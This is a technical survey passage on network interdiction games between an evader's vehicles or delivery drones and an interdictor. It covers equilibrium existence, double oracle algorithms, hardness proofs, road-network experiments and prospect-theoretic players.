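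Suppose the pursuer searches with a small probability ε each night and otherwise guards. This strategy catches a running fugitive with probability 1 − ε and eventually catches a hiding one with probability 1. The pursuer can therefore guarantee a probability of capture arbitrarily close to 1, so the value of the game is 1. But no strategy guarantees exactly 1. For example, a pursuer who always guards never catches a fugitive who always hides.

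This can happen because hiding adds nothing to the evader's cost. In the delivery game, by contrast, every failed attempt takes time, so an endless series of restarts is infinitely bad for the evader. Patek and Bertsekas, in *Stochastic shortest path games* (1999), studied games with this feature, in which one player tries to reach a final state at the lowest total cost and the other interferes. According to Yu's summary of their conditions, the first player must have a strategy that reaches the final state with certainty whatever the opponent does, and any pair of strategies under which play might never end must give that player an infinite cost.

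The restart game satisfies both conditions unless some node with p_n = 1 lies on every path. If no such node exists, the evader can choose a path at random, giving every path a positive probability. Each drone then has a chance of getting through wherever the interdictor waits, so one eventually will. The value is finite, and both players have optimal stationary strategies. Yu proves the same conclusion under weaker conditions that treat the two players alike. Each needs a stationary strategy that protects against an infinite loss, and endless play must be infinitely bad for one of them.

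With two identical routes and attacks that never fail, a matrix entry is 5 + v if the players choose the same route and 10 if they choose different ones. This gives v = 15 minutes, because each drone gets through with probability 1/2 and the vendor loses one drone on average. A vendor who chose a route with a single coin toss and used it for every drone could wait forever, since an interdictor who settled on the same route would stop them all.

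## How are equilibria found when there are too many paths to list?

The linear programs for small games have a variable or a condition for every path, and the methods for restart games also work through every path. Real road networks have too many paths to list. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, give the example of a graph with 20 nodes and a link between every pair, or 190 links. An interdictor who blocks five links has about 2 billion ways to choose them. The evader has about 6.6 × 10^18 paths without loops across all pairs of nodes, and about 1.7 × 10^16 between a fixed origin and destination.

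The maximum-flow method avoids listing the paths when only capture counts and the interdictor attacks once, but most other versions of the game need another method. An optimal lottery often uses only a few of the paths. An algorithm can look for those few if it has procedures, called oracles, that find the best single path against a known lottery over attacks and the best attack against a known lottery over paths. The size of network the algorithm can handle depends largely on how hard these two best responses are to find.

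### Best responses that are shortest paths

The evader's best response is easiest to find when penalties add up along the path, as in the contested-routes game of Černý and colleagues. It is then a shortest path in which arc e has length c_e + x_e d_e, where c_e is the arc's normal cost, d_e is the penalty for an attack and x_e is the probability that the interdictor attacks it. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this path by working outwards from O, settling the nearest nodes first. The method still works with extra restrictions, such as banned turns, as long as the permitted journeys still form flows through some network.

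The delivery-time game of 2017 is less convenient, because an interception delays the drone more the later it reaches the node. The path with the lowest expected time to a node may therefore not be part of the best full path. Suppose a drone can reach node m in 10 minutes along a road with a threat node at minute 6, where the interdictor stops it with probability 0.2, or in 11 minutes along a safe road. The faster road has an expected delay of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 minutes, so the slower road is better by 0.2 minutes if the rest of the journey is safe. If the drone still has to pass a node where the interdictor stops it with probability 0.5, the extra minute adds 0.5 minutes to the expected delay there, and the faster road is better by 0.3 minutes.

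The algorithm therefore has to keep several labels at each node. A label (τ, δ) records the time τ that has elapsed and the expected delay δ so far. Flying for t minutes to node n turns it into

(τ + t, δ + x_n p_n (τ + t))

and at D the expected delivery time is τ + δ. A label can go if another label at the same node is no worse in either number. In the example, (10, 1.2) and (11, 0) both have to stay.

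If all travel times are whole minutes, each node keeps at most one label for each elapsed minute, so the work grows with the length of the journey rather than the number of paths. Some of these labels can also be discarded. Let S be the sum of x_n p_n over the threat nodes still ahead. The objective value of the finished journey is δ + (1 + S)τ plus an amount that does not depend on how the drone reached the node. Since S cannot exceed 1, a label is needed only if it minimises δ + λτ for some λ between 1 and 2.

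If times are whole minutes, a single linear program can solve the entire game. The program has a copy of every node for every minute, and w_{n,τ} is the probability that the evader reaches node n at minute τ. An attack at n causes an expected delay of p_n Σ_τ τ w_{n,τ}, which is linear in the flow through the copies. The evader chooses the flow that minimises the worst case, which requires one condition for each threat node and no list of paths.

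### A budget makes the interdictor pack a knapsack

In the delivery-time game, the interdictor finds its best response by checking the threat nodes one at a time. In the contested-routes game, it has a budget R, and attacking arc e uses r_e of it. If the evader uses arc e with probability w_e, an attack there adds d_e w_e to the expected cost. The interdictor's best response is the set of arcs with the largest total d_e w_e that fits the budget. Finding it is a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

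Choosing the arcs that add the most delay per unit of cost can miss the largest total delay. Suppose the evader must use three arcs, which cost 6, 5 and 5 to attack and add delays of 8, 5 and 5. With a budget of 10, this rule picks the arc that costs 6, which adds a delay of 8 and leaves too little to attack either of the others. Attacking the other two instead adds 10.

The formula Černý and colleagues give for an arc's value in the knapsack also includes the arc's normal cost c_e. This cost should not count, because the evader incurs it whether or not the interdictor attacks. An interdictor who followed the formula would favour long arcs over those where an attack does the most damage.

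Their proof that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard uses the same connection. Take any knapsack problem with n items, where item i has weight r_i and value d_i and the bag holds weight R. Build a network that is a single line of n arcs from O to D. Each arc has a normal cost of 1, and attacking arc i costs r_i and adds d_i. The evader has only one path, so nothing is left to choose on that side, and the payoff is

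n + (sum of d_i over the attacked arcs)

The interdictor's equilibrium strategy is therefore an optimal packing of the knapsack. A fast method for finding equilibria in all contested-routes games would also solve every knapsack problem quickly, and no such method is known.

The proof depends on unequal attack costs. If every attack costs the same and the budget covers k of them, the interdictor attacks the k arcs with the largest d_e w_e. The whole game is then easy to solve too, because any attack probabilities that are at most 1 each and add up to k can be achieved by randomizing over sets of k arcs. The interdictor can therefore choose the probabilities x_e directly, using a linear program that maximizes the length of the shortest path.

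Unequal costs are also manageable when they are small whole numbers. The interdictor can go through the arcs one by one and record the best total for each budget from 0 to R, so the work grows with the number of arcs times R. Černý and colleagues use this method in their experiments.

### When a single meeting ends the journey

Penalties add up if a vehicle drives on after an attack, but not if the first attack stops it, because a second attack on the same path then achieves nothing. Jain and colleagues study the second case, with an interdictor who blocks k arcs and an evader who tries to reach one of several targets of different value. They prove that computing a best response is NP-hard for both players, even with one origin and one target.

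Suppose the evader uses three routes, where routes 1 and 2 share one arc and routes 1 and 3 share another. The interdictor can stop all three by attacking the two shared arcs. With many overlapping routes, finding the fewest arcs that touch every route is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together contain every item. Here the items are routes, and each group is the set of routes that use a particular arc.

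For the evader, the proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true. Each clause of the formula lists three conditions of the form "variable i is true" or "variable i is false", and at least one of them must hold. Jain and colleagues build a network with one stage for each clause, where the evader picks one of three parallel arcs, and one stage for each variable, where the evader picks "true" or "false". The interdictor picks one of the 2n possible conditions on the n variables uniformly at random and blocks every arc labeled with it.

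Every path uses the "true" or the "false" arc of each variable, so at least n of the 2n draws stop it. A path stopped by only n draws never uses both a condition and its opposite. It therefore gives consistent values for the variables, and those values satisfy every clause because the path includes one condition from each. Such a path exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. An evader who could always find the safest path quickly could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

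An earlier algorithm, RANGER, avoided these difficulties by choosing only the probability of attacking each arc and adding up the probabilities along a path. Jain and colleagues show how this goes wrong on a network where three parallel roads lead from O to a town and one road leads on from there to a city. The interdictor blocks two roads. Reaching the town is worth 1 to the evader, and reaching the city is worth 2.

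RANGER blocks each of the three roads with probability 3/5 and the road to the city with probability 1/5. It estimates a chance of capture of 3/5 on the way to the town and 4/5 on the way to the city, so the evader would get 2/5 either way. But an interdictor who blocks the city road also blocks one of the three roads before it, and RANGER's estimate counts both blocks against an evader who takes that road. The true chance of capture on the way to the city is 11/15. Jain and colleagues put it at no more than 3/5 for this example, but their general formula gives 11/15. The evader therefore gets 8/15, or about 0.53, compared with 4/9, or about 0.44, under the best lottery over pairs of roads.

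RANGER's error can be arbitrarily large. If the city is worth 100, the evader's expected payoff against RANGER's solution is about 17. But an interdictor who always blocks the city road and one of the other three at random holds that payoff to 2/3. On road maps of part of Mumbai, RANGER gave a suboptimal solution in at least nine trials out of ten. Its average loss was more than 200, with targets worth 500 on average.

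### The double oracle algorithm

The standard way to solve such games comes from robot planning. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, considered a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. Their double oracle algorithm solves a small game and enlarges it only where a player would gain from having another option:

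1. Start with a few paths and a few attack plans.
2. Solve the game restricted to these with a linear program, which gives a lottery for each player.
3. Find the evader's best response to the interdictor's lottery among all paths, and the interdictor's best response to the evader's lottery among all plans.
4. Add these to the restricted game and return to step 2, unless neither of them improves on the current lotteries.

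Each round also gives bounds on the value of the game. If the evader's best response to the interdictor's lottery costs L, the value is at least L, because the interdictor can guarantee that much by playing that lottery. If the interdictor's best response to the evader's lottery yields U, the value is at most U, because the evader can hold the expected cost to U or less by playing that lottery. When the gap U − L is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and the algorithm can stop.

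Take the two-route network with the delivery-time payoff, and add a route C that takes 13 minutes and passes a threat node c. The algorithm starts with route A and node b:

| Round | Restricted game | Value of restricted game | Evader's best response | Interdictor's best response | Bounds on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A against b | 10 | A, 10 minutes | a, 14 minutes | 10 to 14 |
| 2 | A against a, b | 14 | B, 12 minutes | a, 14 minutes | 12 to 14 |
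| 3 | A, B against a, b | 12.86 | nothing better | nothing better | 12.86 |

In the third round, route C would take 13 minutes and an attack at c would catch nobody, so the algorithm stops without adding C or c. On a road network, it likewise leaves out almost all paths.

The algorithm always ends, because at worst it adds every strategy and solves the full game. But it adds at most one strategy for each player per round, so it is slow whenever every equilibrium uses a great many strategies. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) proves that the algorithm can need exponentially many rounds in a different attack-and-defence game on graphs.

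McMahan and colleagues compared the double oracle algorithm with a single large linear program on maps of a hall divided into grids. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor positions, the linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory, and the double oracle took 18. On the smallest grid, the linear program took 57 seconds and the double oracle took 2. The double oracle never needed more than 47 rounds.

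They also describe a single oracle version for games in which one player has few strategies. The algorithm starts with all of that player's strategies and adds only the other player's. This suits the delivery-time game, where the interdictor has one strategy for each threat node and the label method supplies the paths.

Jain and colleagues applied the double oracle to games where a single meeting ends the evader's journey. Finding either player's best response in these games is NP-hard, so they used integer programming, which searches over whole-number choices and can take very long. On a Mumbai map with 252 nodes, the computation took 17 seconds when the interdictor blocked one road and about nine and a half hours when it blocked four. On a graph with 50 nodes and two attacks, the approximation gap fell to 1 percent of the largest possible target value after about 210 rounds, while the exact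 solution took 310. Later solvers handled road networks with tens of thousands of arcs, but *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that they could need days or more.

### Contested routes on real road networks

Černý and colleagues have an easier task because penalties add up in their game, so one best response is a shortest path and the other a knapsack with small whole-number costs. They tested the double oracle on two road networks in southern California and one in eastern Ukraine. An attack adds a penalty of 3 on a bridge and 1 on any other arc, and attacks near either end of the journey cost more. With a tolerance of 0.1, an ordinary processor and code that they had not optimised, they got these times:

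| Road network | Nodes | Arcs | Budget 1 | Budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, smaller | 10,440 | 28,316 | 2.4 seconds, 37 rounds | 8.8 seconds, 99 rounds |
| California, larger | 56,410 | 158,676 | 20.1 seconds, 53 rounds | 84.1 seconds, 140 rounds |
| Ukraine | 5,730 | 18,110 | 1.2 seconds, 19 rounds | 2.7 seconds, 49 rounds |

One hundred forty rounds were enough on a network with more than 150,000 arcs, and the time grew only about fourfold as the budget rose from 1 to 6.

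To show what randomising is worth, Černý and colleagues calculated the throughput, which is the chance that a vehicle arrives if each attack it meets stops it with probability 0.5 on a bridge and 0.2 elsewhere. They compared the evader's lottery with the fastest route and with a fixed route that avoids bridges where it can. The interdictor knows each fixed route and attacks it as well as a budget of 6 allows:

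| Road network | Lottery over paths | Fastest route | Cautious fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, smaller | 70% | 3.1% | 10% |
| California, larger | 29% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| Ukraine | 71% | 8% | 20% |

On the larger California network, the interdictor can place six attacks on bridges along the fastest route, and no other fixed route does better. The lottery does less well there than on the other networks because every path has to use the same bottlenecks.

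The evader may also prepare for the wrong opponent. Černý and colleagues computed a lottery for each budget from 1 to 6 and then let interdictors with other budgets respond to it. The throughputs for the extreme cases are:

| Road network | Planned for 6, faces 6 | Planned for 1, faces 6 | Planned for 1, faces 1 | Planned for 6, faces 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, smaller | 70% | 38% | 90% | 86% |
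| California, larger | 29% | 26% | 75% | 64% |
| Ukraine | 71% | 42% | 88% | 90% |

Underestimating the interdictor's budget reduced the evader's chance of getting through by about 30 percentage points on two of the networks, while overestimating it reduced that chance by at most 11 points on any network. The worst mistake on the larger California network was an intermediate one, in which an evader who had planned for a budget of 3 faced a budget of 6 and got through only 16 percent of the time.

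These percentages need some care because the players optimise total penalties, not throughput. On the Ukrainian network, against an interdictor with a budget of 6, the lottery computed for a budget of 5 gets 80 percent of vehicles through, while the lottery computed for a budget of 6 gets 71 percent through. On the smaller California network, the reported throughput at budget 6 is 70 percent, but the published breakdown of how many attacks a vehicle meets implies 57 percent. Either figure is far above the 3.1 percent for the fastest route.

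### Paying for each attack

In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet find an equilibrium in polynomial time even though the interdictor may attack any set of arcs at once. In their game, one attack is enough to stop everything on a path. The ordinary linear program for this game would have more than 2^E constraints on a network with E arcs.

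In their game, the evader sends goods that can be split over many paths. If one unit is worth 1 to each player, the evader gains 1 for each unit that arrives and loses b_e for each unit it sends along arc e. The interdictor gains 1 for each unit it stops and loses r_e for each arc e it attacks, with no other limit on its attacks.

The interdictor gains from attacking arc e only if more than r_e units use it. The evader therefore looks for the most profitable flow that puts at most r_e units on each arc, or fewer if the arc has a smaller capacity. Adding an arc from D back to O that earns 1 for each unit makes this a minimum-cost circulation problem, for which fast algorithms exist. The dual of this problem assigns a value ρ_e to each arc e, and Dahan and colleagues prove that ρ_e is the probability that the interdictor attacks e.

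Suppose two roads lead from O to a town, a cheap one with transport cost b = 0.1 per unit and an expensive one with b = 0.4, and a single road with b = 0.1 leads from the town to D. Attacking either road into the town costs 1, and attacking the road out costs 1.5. The evader sends 1 unit by the cheap road and 0.5 by the expensive one. The interdictor attacks the road out of town with probability 0.5, attacks the cheap road with probability 0.3, and does nothing with probability 0.2. Goods sent by the cheap road then get through with probability 0.2 and cost 0.2 per unit to move, while goods sent by the expensive road get through with probability 0.5 and cost 0.5. The evader therefore breaks even on both routes, and each of the interdictor's attacks stops just enough goods to cover its cost.

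The interdictor must never attack both roads of the cheap route at once. If it decided independently for each, it would stop goods there with probability only 0.65, and the evader would earn 0.15 on every unit. RANGER has this problem, and the main theorem of Dahan and colleagues shows that the interdictor can always avoid it in their game. Their algorithm picks a group of arcs with at most one on any path where the probabilities leave no slack. It assigns as much probability as it can to attacking these arcs together, subtracts that probability from each of them, and repeats. If two copies of the example network lie side by side, the interdictor attacks a road in each at the same time.

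The proof requires that the network have no cycles and that transport costs add up along a path. If two paths cross in a town, swapping the parts after that town gives two new paths with the same total cost. The interdictor then has to stop the new pair with the same total probability as the old pair, which lets the algorithm meet the requirements for all paths at once. For a network with V nodes and E arcs, the number of steps is at most proportional to V²E³.

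The knapsack problem disappears when the interdictor pays for each attack. On the single line of arcs in the hardness proof, it can then decide about each arc separately by comparing the attack's gain with its cost. Against an arbitrary flow, the interdictor would still face the covering problem of finding arcs that many paths share. That problem disappears at equilibrium because an equilibrium flow never puts more than r_e units on an arc e, so no set of attacks can stop more than it costs. When the interdictor instead removes a limited number of arcs, and that number may grow with the network, the shipper's problem is NP-hard, a result that Dahan and colleagues credit to Disser and Matuschke.

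### Interdictors that move

So far, the interdictor's attacks have been fixed in place. In *MLN-EIGS*, several pursuers patrol a road network while a fugitive heads for an exit. If each node is copied for every time step, both sides' movements become paths through the copies.

Let P(n,t) be the probability that a pursuer is at node n at time t. If meetings at different places and times were independent, the fugitive's chance of escape along a path would be the product of 1 − P(n,t) over the pairs (n,t) on it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the safest path is a shortest path in which each pair has length −log(1 − P(n,t)). Dijkstra's algorithm can find it.

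But the pursuers draw one plan for the whole chase, so the meetings are not independent. Suppose they toss a coin to choose between two plans. If one plan guards two nodes on the fugitive's path and the other guards neither, the chance of capture is 1/2. If each plan guards one of the two nodes, capture is certain. The product formula gives 3/4 in both cases. Without the independence assumption, the fugitive faces the kind of problem that Jain and colleagues proved NP-hard, so the shortest-path method is exact only for the simplified game.

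For the pursuers, *MLN-EIGS* gives each of the fugitive's paths a colour and looks for a patrol that touches as many colours as possible within a time limit. Deciding whether one patrol can touch them all is NP-complete, by another reduction from 3-SAT, so the algorithm repeatedly sends the patrol to the nearest place with a new colour. This rule has no performance guarantee, and it treats all the fugitive's paths as equally likely, even when the current lottery gives them different probabilities. It also weakens the stopping test of the double oracle, because failing to find a better patrol no longer proves that none exists.

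The tests used a map of central Kolkata with 461 nodes and 1,020 arcs. In 12 of the 25 cases, an exact method based on integer programming also produced a solution, and in the other 13 the fugitive could not reach an exit in time. *MLN-EIGS* was faster in all 12, taking 2.5 seconds against 15.1 in one case. The two methods gave the same chance of capture in seven cases, but in the other five the chance was lower with *MLN-EIGS*, by 0.086 to 0.385.

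The published table also contains two pairs of cases with identical settings but different results. The chances of capture with *MLN-EIGS* are 0.615 and 1 in the first pair, and 0.792 and 1 in the second. The speed advantage is clear, but the table is weak evidence about how good the patrols are.

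## What happens when the players misjudge risks and delays?

The games so far assume that both players judge every probability correctly and compare strategies by their average results. People often do neither. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose under risk, and Sanjab and colleagues built it into their 2017 game.

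### Prospect theory in the delivery game

In prospect theory, people judge a result by comparing it with a reference point. For a drone delivery, this could be a promised time R of 30 minutes. A late delivery hurts the evader more than an equally early one pleases, by a factor λ called the loss multiplier. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For this last effect, the 2017 game uses a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec:

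w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

The rationality parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the weight w(p) equals p, and as γ falls, all probabilities look more and more alike:

| True probability | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weight at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

For path h and an attack at node n, the evader compares the perceived average time with the target:

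a = f^h(D) + l_hn w(p_n) f^h(n) − R

The evader perceives a loss of λa^β if a is positive and a gain of (−a)^α if a is negative. Both exponents are below 1, so each additional minute matters less than the one before. The interdictor uses the same kind of formula with gains and losses swapped.

The 2017 formula simplifies prospect theory by applying the reference point to an average. Suppose the reference point is a target of 12 minutes in the two-route network, and the evader takes route A while the interdictor waits at a. The delivery takes either 10 minutes, which is early, or 15, which is late. Prospect theory would value these two outcomes separately, but the formula values only their perceived average, so it treats the gamble like a certain delay equal to that average.

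### Two matrices instead of one

A distorted evader and a distorted interdictor no longer share a payoff matrix, and the game stops being zero-sum. Take the two-route network with a target of 12 minutes and suppose that the evader counts each late minute twice (λ = 2) but judges probabilities correctly and has exponents of 1. The interdictor still counts plain minutes. In the table, the evader's loss comes first and the interdictor's gain second:

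| | Interdictor at a | Interdictor at b |
|---|---|---|
| Evader on A | 4, 14 | −2, 10 |
| Evader on B | 0, 12 | 6, 15 |

An evader who guards against the worst case in their own matrix takes A with probability 1/2, up from 3/7 without loss aversion. In general the probability is 3λ/(5λ + 2), which rises towards 0.6 as λ grows. The larger λ is, the less the two minutes that A saves when nobody attacks matter relative to the delays from meeting the interdictor, which make the average delivery two minutes late on A and three minutes late on B.

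The interdictor's security strategy is still to wait at a with probability 5/7. But this strategy and the evader's do not form an equilibrium. If the interdictor plays this strategy, the evader's average loss is 2.29 on A and 1.71 on B, so the evader would rather always take B. If the evader keeps to its own strategy, the interdictor gets 13 minutes at a and 12.5 at b, so it would rather always wait at a.

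Sanjab and colleagues note that when the two players' matrices differ, security strategies need not form a saddle point. They use these strategies anyway, because neither player is likely to know how the other misjudges risks and delays. An equilibrium still exists by Nash's theorem, because each player's payoff is still an ordinary expected value over the cells of a finite matrix. In the example, the evader takes A with probability 3/7 and the interdictor waits at a with probability 2/3. Each player's odds must make the other indifferent, so the evader's loss aversion has changed only the interdictor's odds. The average delivery still takes 12.86 minutes.

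### The 2017 simulations

Sanjab and colleagues tested the effects on their graph with ten nodes and 18 paths. Both players had a target of 30 minutes. The parameters were λ = 5, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 unless a test varied them.

As both players' γ fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected delivery time rose by 11 percent. At γ = 0.1, the players perceive attack success probabilities of 0.2 to 0.8 as lying between 0.35 and 0.42. The evader then sees little reason for a detour and takes the shortest path with probability 0.94, even though that path passes through the most dangerous node. The interdictor concentrates on nodes 5 and 8, which lie on the same path.

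Loss aversion worked in the same direction. As the evader's aversion to missing its target delivery time (λ) rose from 1 to 10, the probability of taking the shortest path rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The expected delivery time also rose, so the evader missed the target by more on average.

These percentages describe one small graph with parameters that Sanjab and colleagues assumed, and no human subjects chose routes or ambush sites. The 11 percent figure compares two degrees of distortion, since a player with γ = 0.9 still has a reference time and a loss multiplier. It is also unclear whose judgement the model describes, because a company that computes its odds with a linear program would not misjudge them in this way. In 2019, Sanjab and colleagues answered that the drone flies by itself but people with bounded rationality design its strategy.

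### Target times in the restart game

The 2019 game allows any number of lost drones, so a single choice of path can lead to infinitely many delivery times. If players overweighted each unlikely outcome separately, the weights would add up to more than 1. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, avoids this by weighting the chance of doing at least as badly as a given outcome. The chance of losing at least k drones at node n is p_n^k, so if all these outcomes are late, the weight on losing exactly k is w(p_n^k) − w(p_n^(k+1)). The 2019 game also replaces Prelec's formula with an older one:

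w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If the interdictor always meets the evader at node a on route A of the two-route network, the evader loses ten or more drones about one time in nine. With γ = 0.5, the evader treats this chance as one in five.

In the first set of simulations, both players misjudged risks and delays and had the same target. Compared with the rational solution, in which a delivery takes about 23 time units, the expected delivery time was 7.5 percent shorter with a target of 15 and 14.4 percent longer with a target of 30.

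The low target helps the evader because people tend to gamble when all their options are losses. The shortest path takes 16.76, so with a target of 15 every delivery is late. With the exponent of 0.6 that Sanjab and colleagues use, a certain delivery time of 22 counts as a loss of 7^0.6 = 3.21, before the loss multiplier. A coin toss between 17 and 28 counts as a loss of only 3.09, although its average time is longer, at 22.5. At the lowest targets, the evader therefore takes the short, risky path.

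For the interdictor, the same delays are all gains, and people tend to play safe with gains. With a target of 10, the interdictor spreads its attacks mainly over nodes 7, 8 and 9, because every path passes through one of them, so it does not concentrate on the path the evader takes. With high targets, the interdictor attacks more nodes and the evader moves to longer paths. For targets of 25 and above, the evader would have done better by taking the shortest path.

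The largest loss occurred when only the evader's judgment was distorted. At γ = 0.25, the expected time was 21.5 percent longer than in the rational solution. The evader took the path through nodes 3, 5 and 9, while the interdictor attacked mainly at 5 and 8. Against the same attacks, a rational evader would have gone through 3, 6 and 8 and cut the expected time by 30.3 percent, to below its level in the rational solution, so preparing for a distorted evader makes the interdictor vulnerable if the evader is rational.

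The 21.5 percent figure is hard to interpret because the weighting formula gives inconsistent weights at γ = 0.25. Cumulative prospect theory requires weights to rise with the probability, but the formula gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of 0.106 and a probability of 0.3 a weight of only 0.099. An evader with these weights would prefer a 30 percent risk of a delay to a 1 percent risk of the same delay.

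Loss aversion also had a different effect than in 2017. When the evader's loss-aversion parameter λ rose from 1 to 5, the extra time compared with the rational solution fell from 4.14 percent to 1.3 percent. But 1.3 percent is smaller than the error in the rational solution that pattern search found, since a rational interdictor can guarantee at least 23.58, about 2.5 percent more than that solution. The simulations therefore do not clearly show whether loss aversion hurts the evader.

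### Does an equilibrium exist?

In the 2017 game, players misjudge the probability that an attack succeeds, but not the probabilities in the lotteries over paths and nodes. If they misjudge the lottery probabilities too, Nash's theorem no longer applies, because a player who values two routes equally may value a lottery between them differently.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, showed that when players misjudge risks, an equilibrium can fail to exist even if their money payoffs are zero-sum. In his example, a hider puts one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and a chooser picks a hand. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the players must randomise in any equilibrium. But a player who strictly prefers either of two equally good options to a lottery between them will never randomise, so if one player has such preferences, no equilibrium exists. The game with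 two identical hiding places still has an equilibrium, because every strategy has the same chance of winning against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

Players who like or dislike randomising are not rare. Crawford cites an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which 45 percent of the observations were inconsistent with indifference to randomising. Of these, 59 percent fitted a taste for it and 41 percent a dislike of it.

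Crawford's remedy is to treat the probabilities as the opponent's beliefs about a choice that may not be random. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player's beliefs give positive probability only to the opponent's best responses. Crawford proved that every finite game has one if the players' preferences are continuous. The result extends to games with shared chance events, such as whether an attack succeeds. For players who do not mind randomising, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as an ordinary equilibrium.

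Keskin (2016), in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, proved a similar existence result for players who follow cumulative prospect theory. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, studied what happens if such players randomise deliberately. In their example, Alice prefers a 34 percent chance of $20,000 to a 17 percent chance of $30,000. But she likes a lottery that gives her the first gamble 16 times out of 17 and the second otherwise better than either, because she overweights the resulting 1 percent chance of $30,000. If the lottery selects the second gamble, she will want to switch back to the first, so she needs a device that makes the draw and acts on it before she can change the choice. They call this a black-box strategy, and an example would be an autopilot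 that picks its own route at random.

Black-box strategies do not guarantee an equilibrium either. Consider this game, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both players judge probabilities correctly, each chooses between their two options with equal probability. Suppose instead that the row player uses Prelec's weights with γ = 0.5. If column 1 has a probability below 0.34, the row player always picks row 0. Above 0.34, the row player picks row 1 with probability at least 0.996, often keeping a tiny chance of the payoff of 4. The column player would randomise only if the row player chose each row half the time, which never happens, so there is no equilibrium.

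Phade and Anantharam distinguish four kinds of equilibrium:

| What each player uses | What the opponent knows | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| A definite choice | The choice | No |
| A definite choice | Only the odds of each choice | Yes |
| A black-box lottery | The lottery | No |
| A black-box lottery | Only the odds of each lottery | Yes |

The existence theorems thus cover an evader whose route the interdictor can only guess, but not always one whose exact lottery the interdictor knows.

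*On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Phade and Anantharam, 2017) reports that Keskin also showed that equilibria in fixed choices are the same for distorted and rational players. This holds when the result of every pair of choices is certain. In an interdiction game, an attack may fail, so the result can be uncertain even when both players' choices are fixed. In the two-route network, a rational evader always takes route A as long as p_a is at most 0.4. If the evader weights probabilities by Prelec's function but still measures delays in plain minutes, the threshold rises to 0.43 at γ = 0.5 and 0.66 at γ = 0.1.

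Phade and Anantharam also studied correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies and tells each player only their own part. For rational players, any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, but under cumulative prospect theory the set of correlated equilibria can consist of separate pieces. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2025), in *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, still describe the effect of prospect theory on the set of equilibria as poorly understood.

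### When the leader's payoff jumps

Distortion also causes problems for an interdictor who commits first and reveals the probability of choosing each node. In a zero-sum game, the interdictor's payoff stays the same when the evader switches between paths it considers equally good, but the payoff can change if the evader misjudges the times.

Suppose the evader in the two-route network uses Prelec's weights with γ = 0.5, the interdictor judges correctly, and the police clear the path after one interception. If the interdictor waits at a with probability r, the evader believes that A takes 10 + 3.12r minutes and B takes 14.61 − 2.61r. The two times are equal at r = 0.805, but the true averages at that point are 13.22 minutes on A and 12.59 on B. As r increases towards 0.805, the evader stays on A and the interdictor's payoff rises towards 13.22. Just above 0.805, the evader switches to B and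 the payoff drops by 38 seconds.

At exactly 0.805 the evader is indifferent between A and B. If the evader then takes A, 0.805 is the interdictor's best commitment and yields 13.22 minutes. If the evader takes B, no best commitment exists, because the interdictor can always do slightly better by moving closer to 0.805 from below. This matters little in practice, since the interdictor can still get within a fraction of a second of 13.22 minutes. Finding such a point on a larger graph is a more serious difficulty, and Sanjab and colleagues again rely on pattern search.

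### Evaders who make random mistakes

Prospect theory gives the evader a systematic bias. Another approach assumes that the evader makes random errors, with small errors more common than large ones. In Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, the interdictor first commits to odds of guarding each critical node. The evader then takes path h with probability proportional to

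exp(U(h)/μ)

where U(h) is the path's total utility to the evader and μ sets the size of the errors. This is quantal response. If utility is minus the travel time and μ is one minute, an evader with two routes takes the faster one 73 percent of the time when it saves a minute and 95 percent when it saves three. As μ approaches 0, the evader becomes rational.

Random errors help the interdictor much less than a bias does. In the two-route network, an interdictor who waits at node a with probability 5/7 makes both routes take 12.86 minutes on average, so choosing the wrong route does not cause the evader any extra delay. Adjusting the odds to exploit errors with μ = 1 minute gains the interdictor less than half a second, while exploiting the biased evader gains about 22 seconds. With random errors, the payoff changes smoothly with the interdictor's odds, since the evader shifts gradually from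 one route to the other.

Mai and colleagues prove that the interdictor's problem is NP-hard even against a rational evader, by a reduction from the problem of choosing groups of three items so that each item appears exactly once. Their proof relies on several kinds of guards and on players whose interests are not exactly opposed, so it does not contradict the fast maximum-flow solution of the capture game.

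For an evader with random errors, the formula seems to require a sum over every path. Mai and colleagues avoid this by computing the sum backwards from the destination. Let v_s be the utility of visiting node s, and let Z_s be the sum of exp(U/μ) over all paths from s to D, so that Z_D = 1. Then

Z_s = exp(v_s/μ) · Σ Z_k

where k runs over the nodes that the evader can reach next. One system of linear equations gives all the sums they need if the network has no cycles. They then improve the interdictor's odds step by step, though this may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

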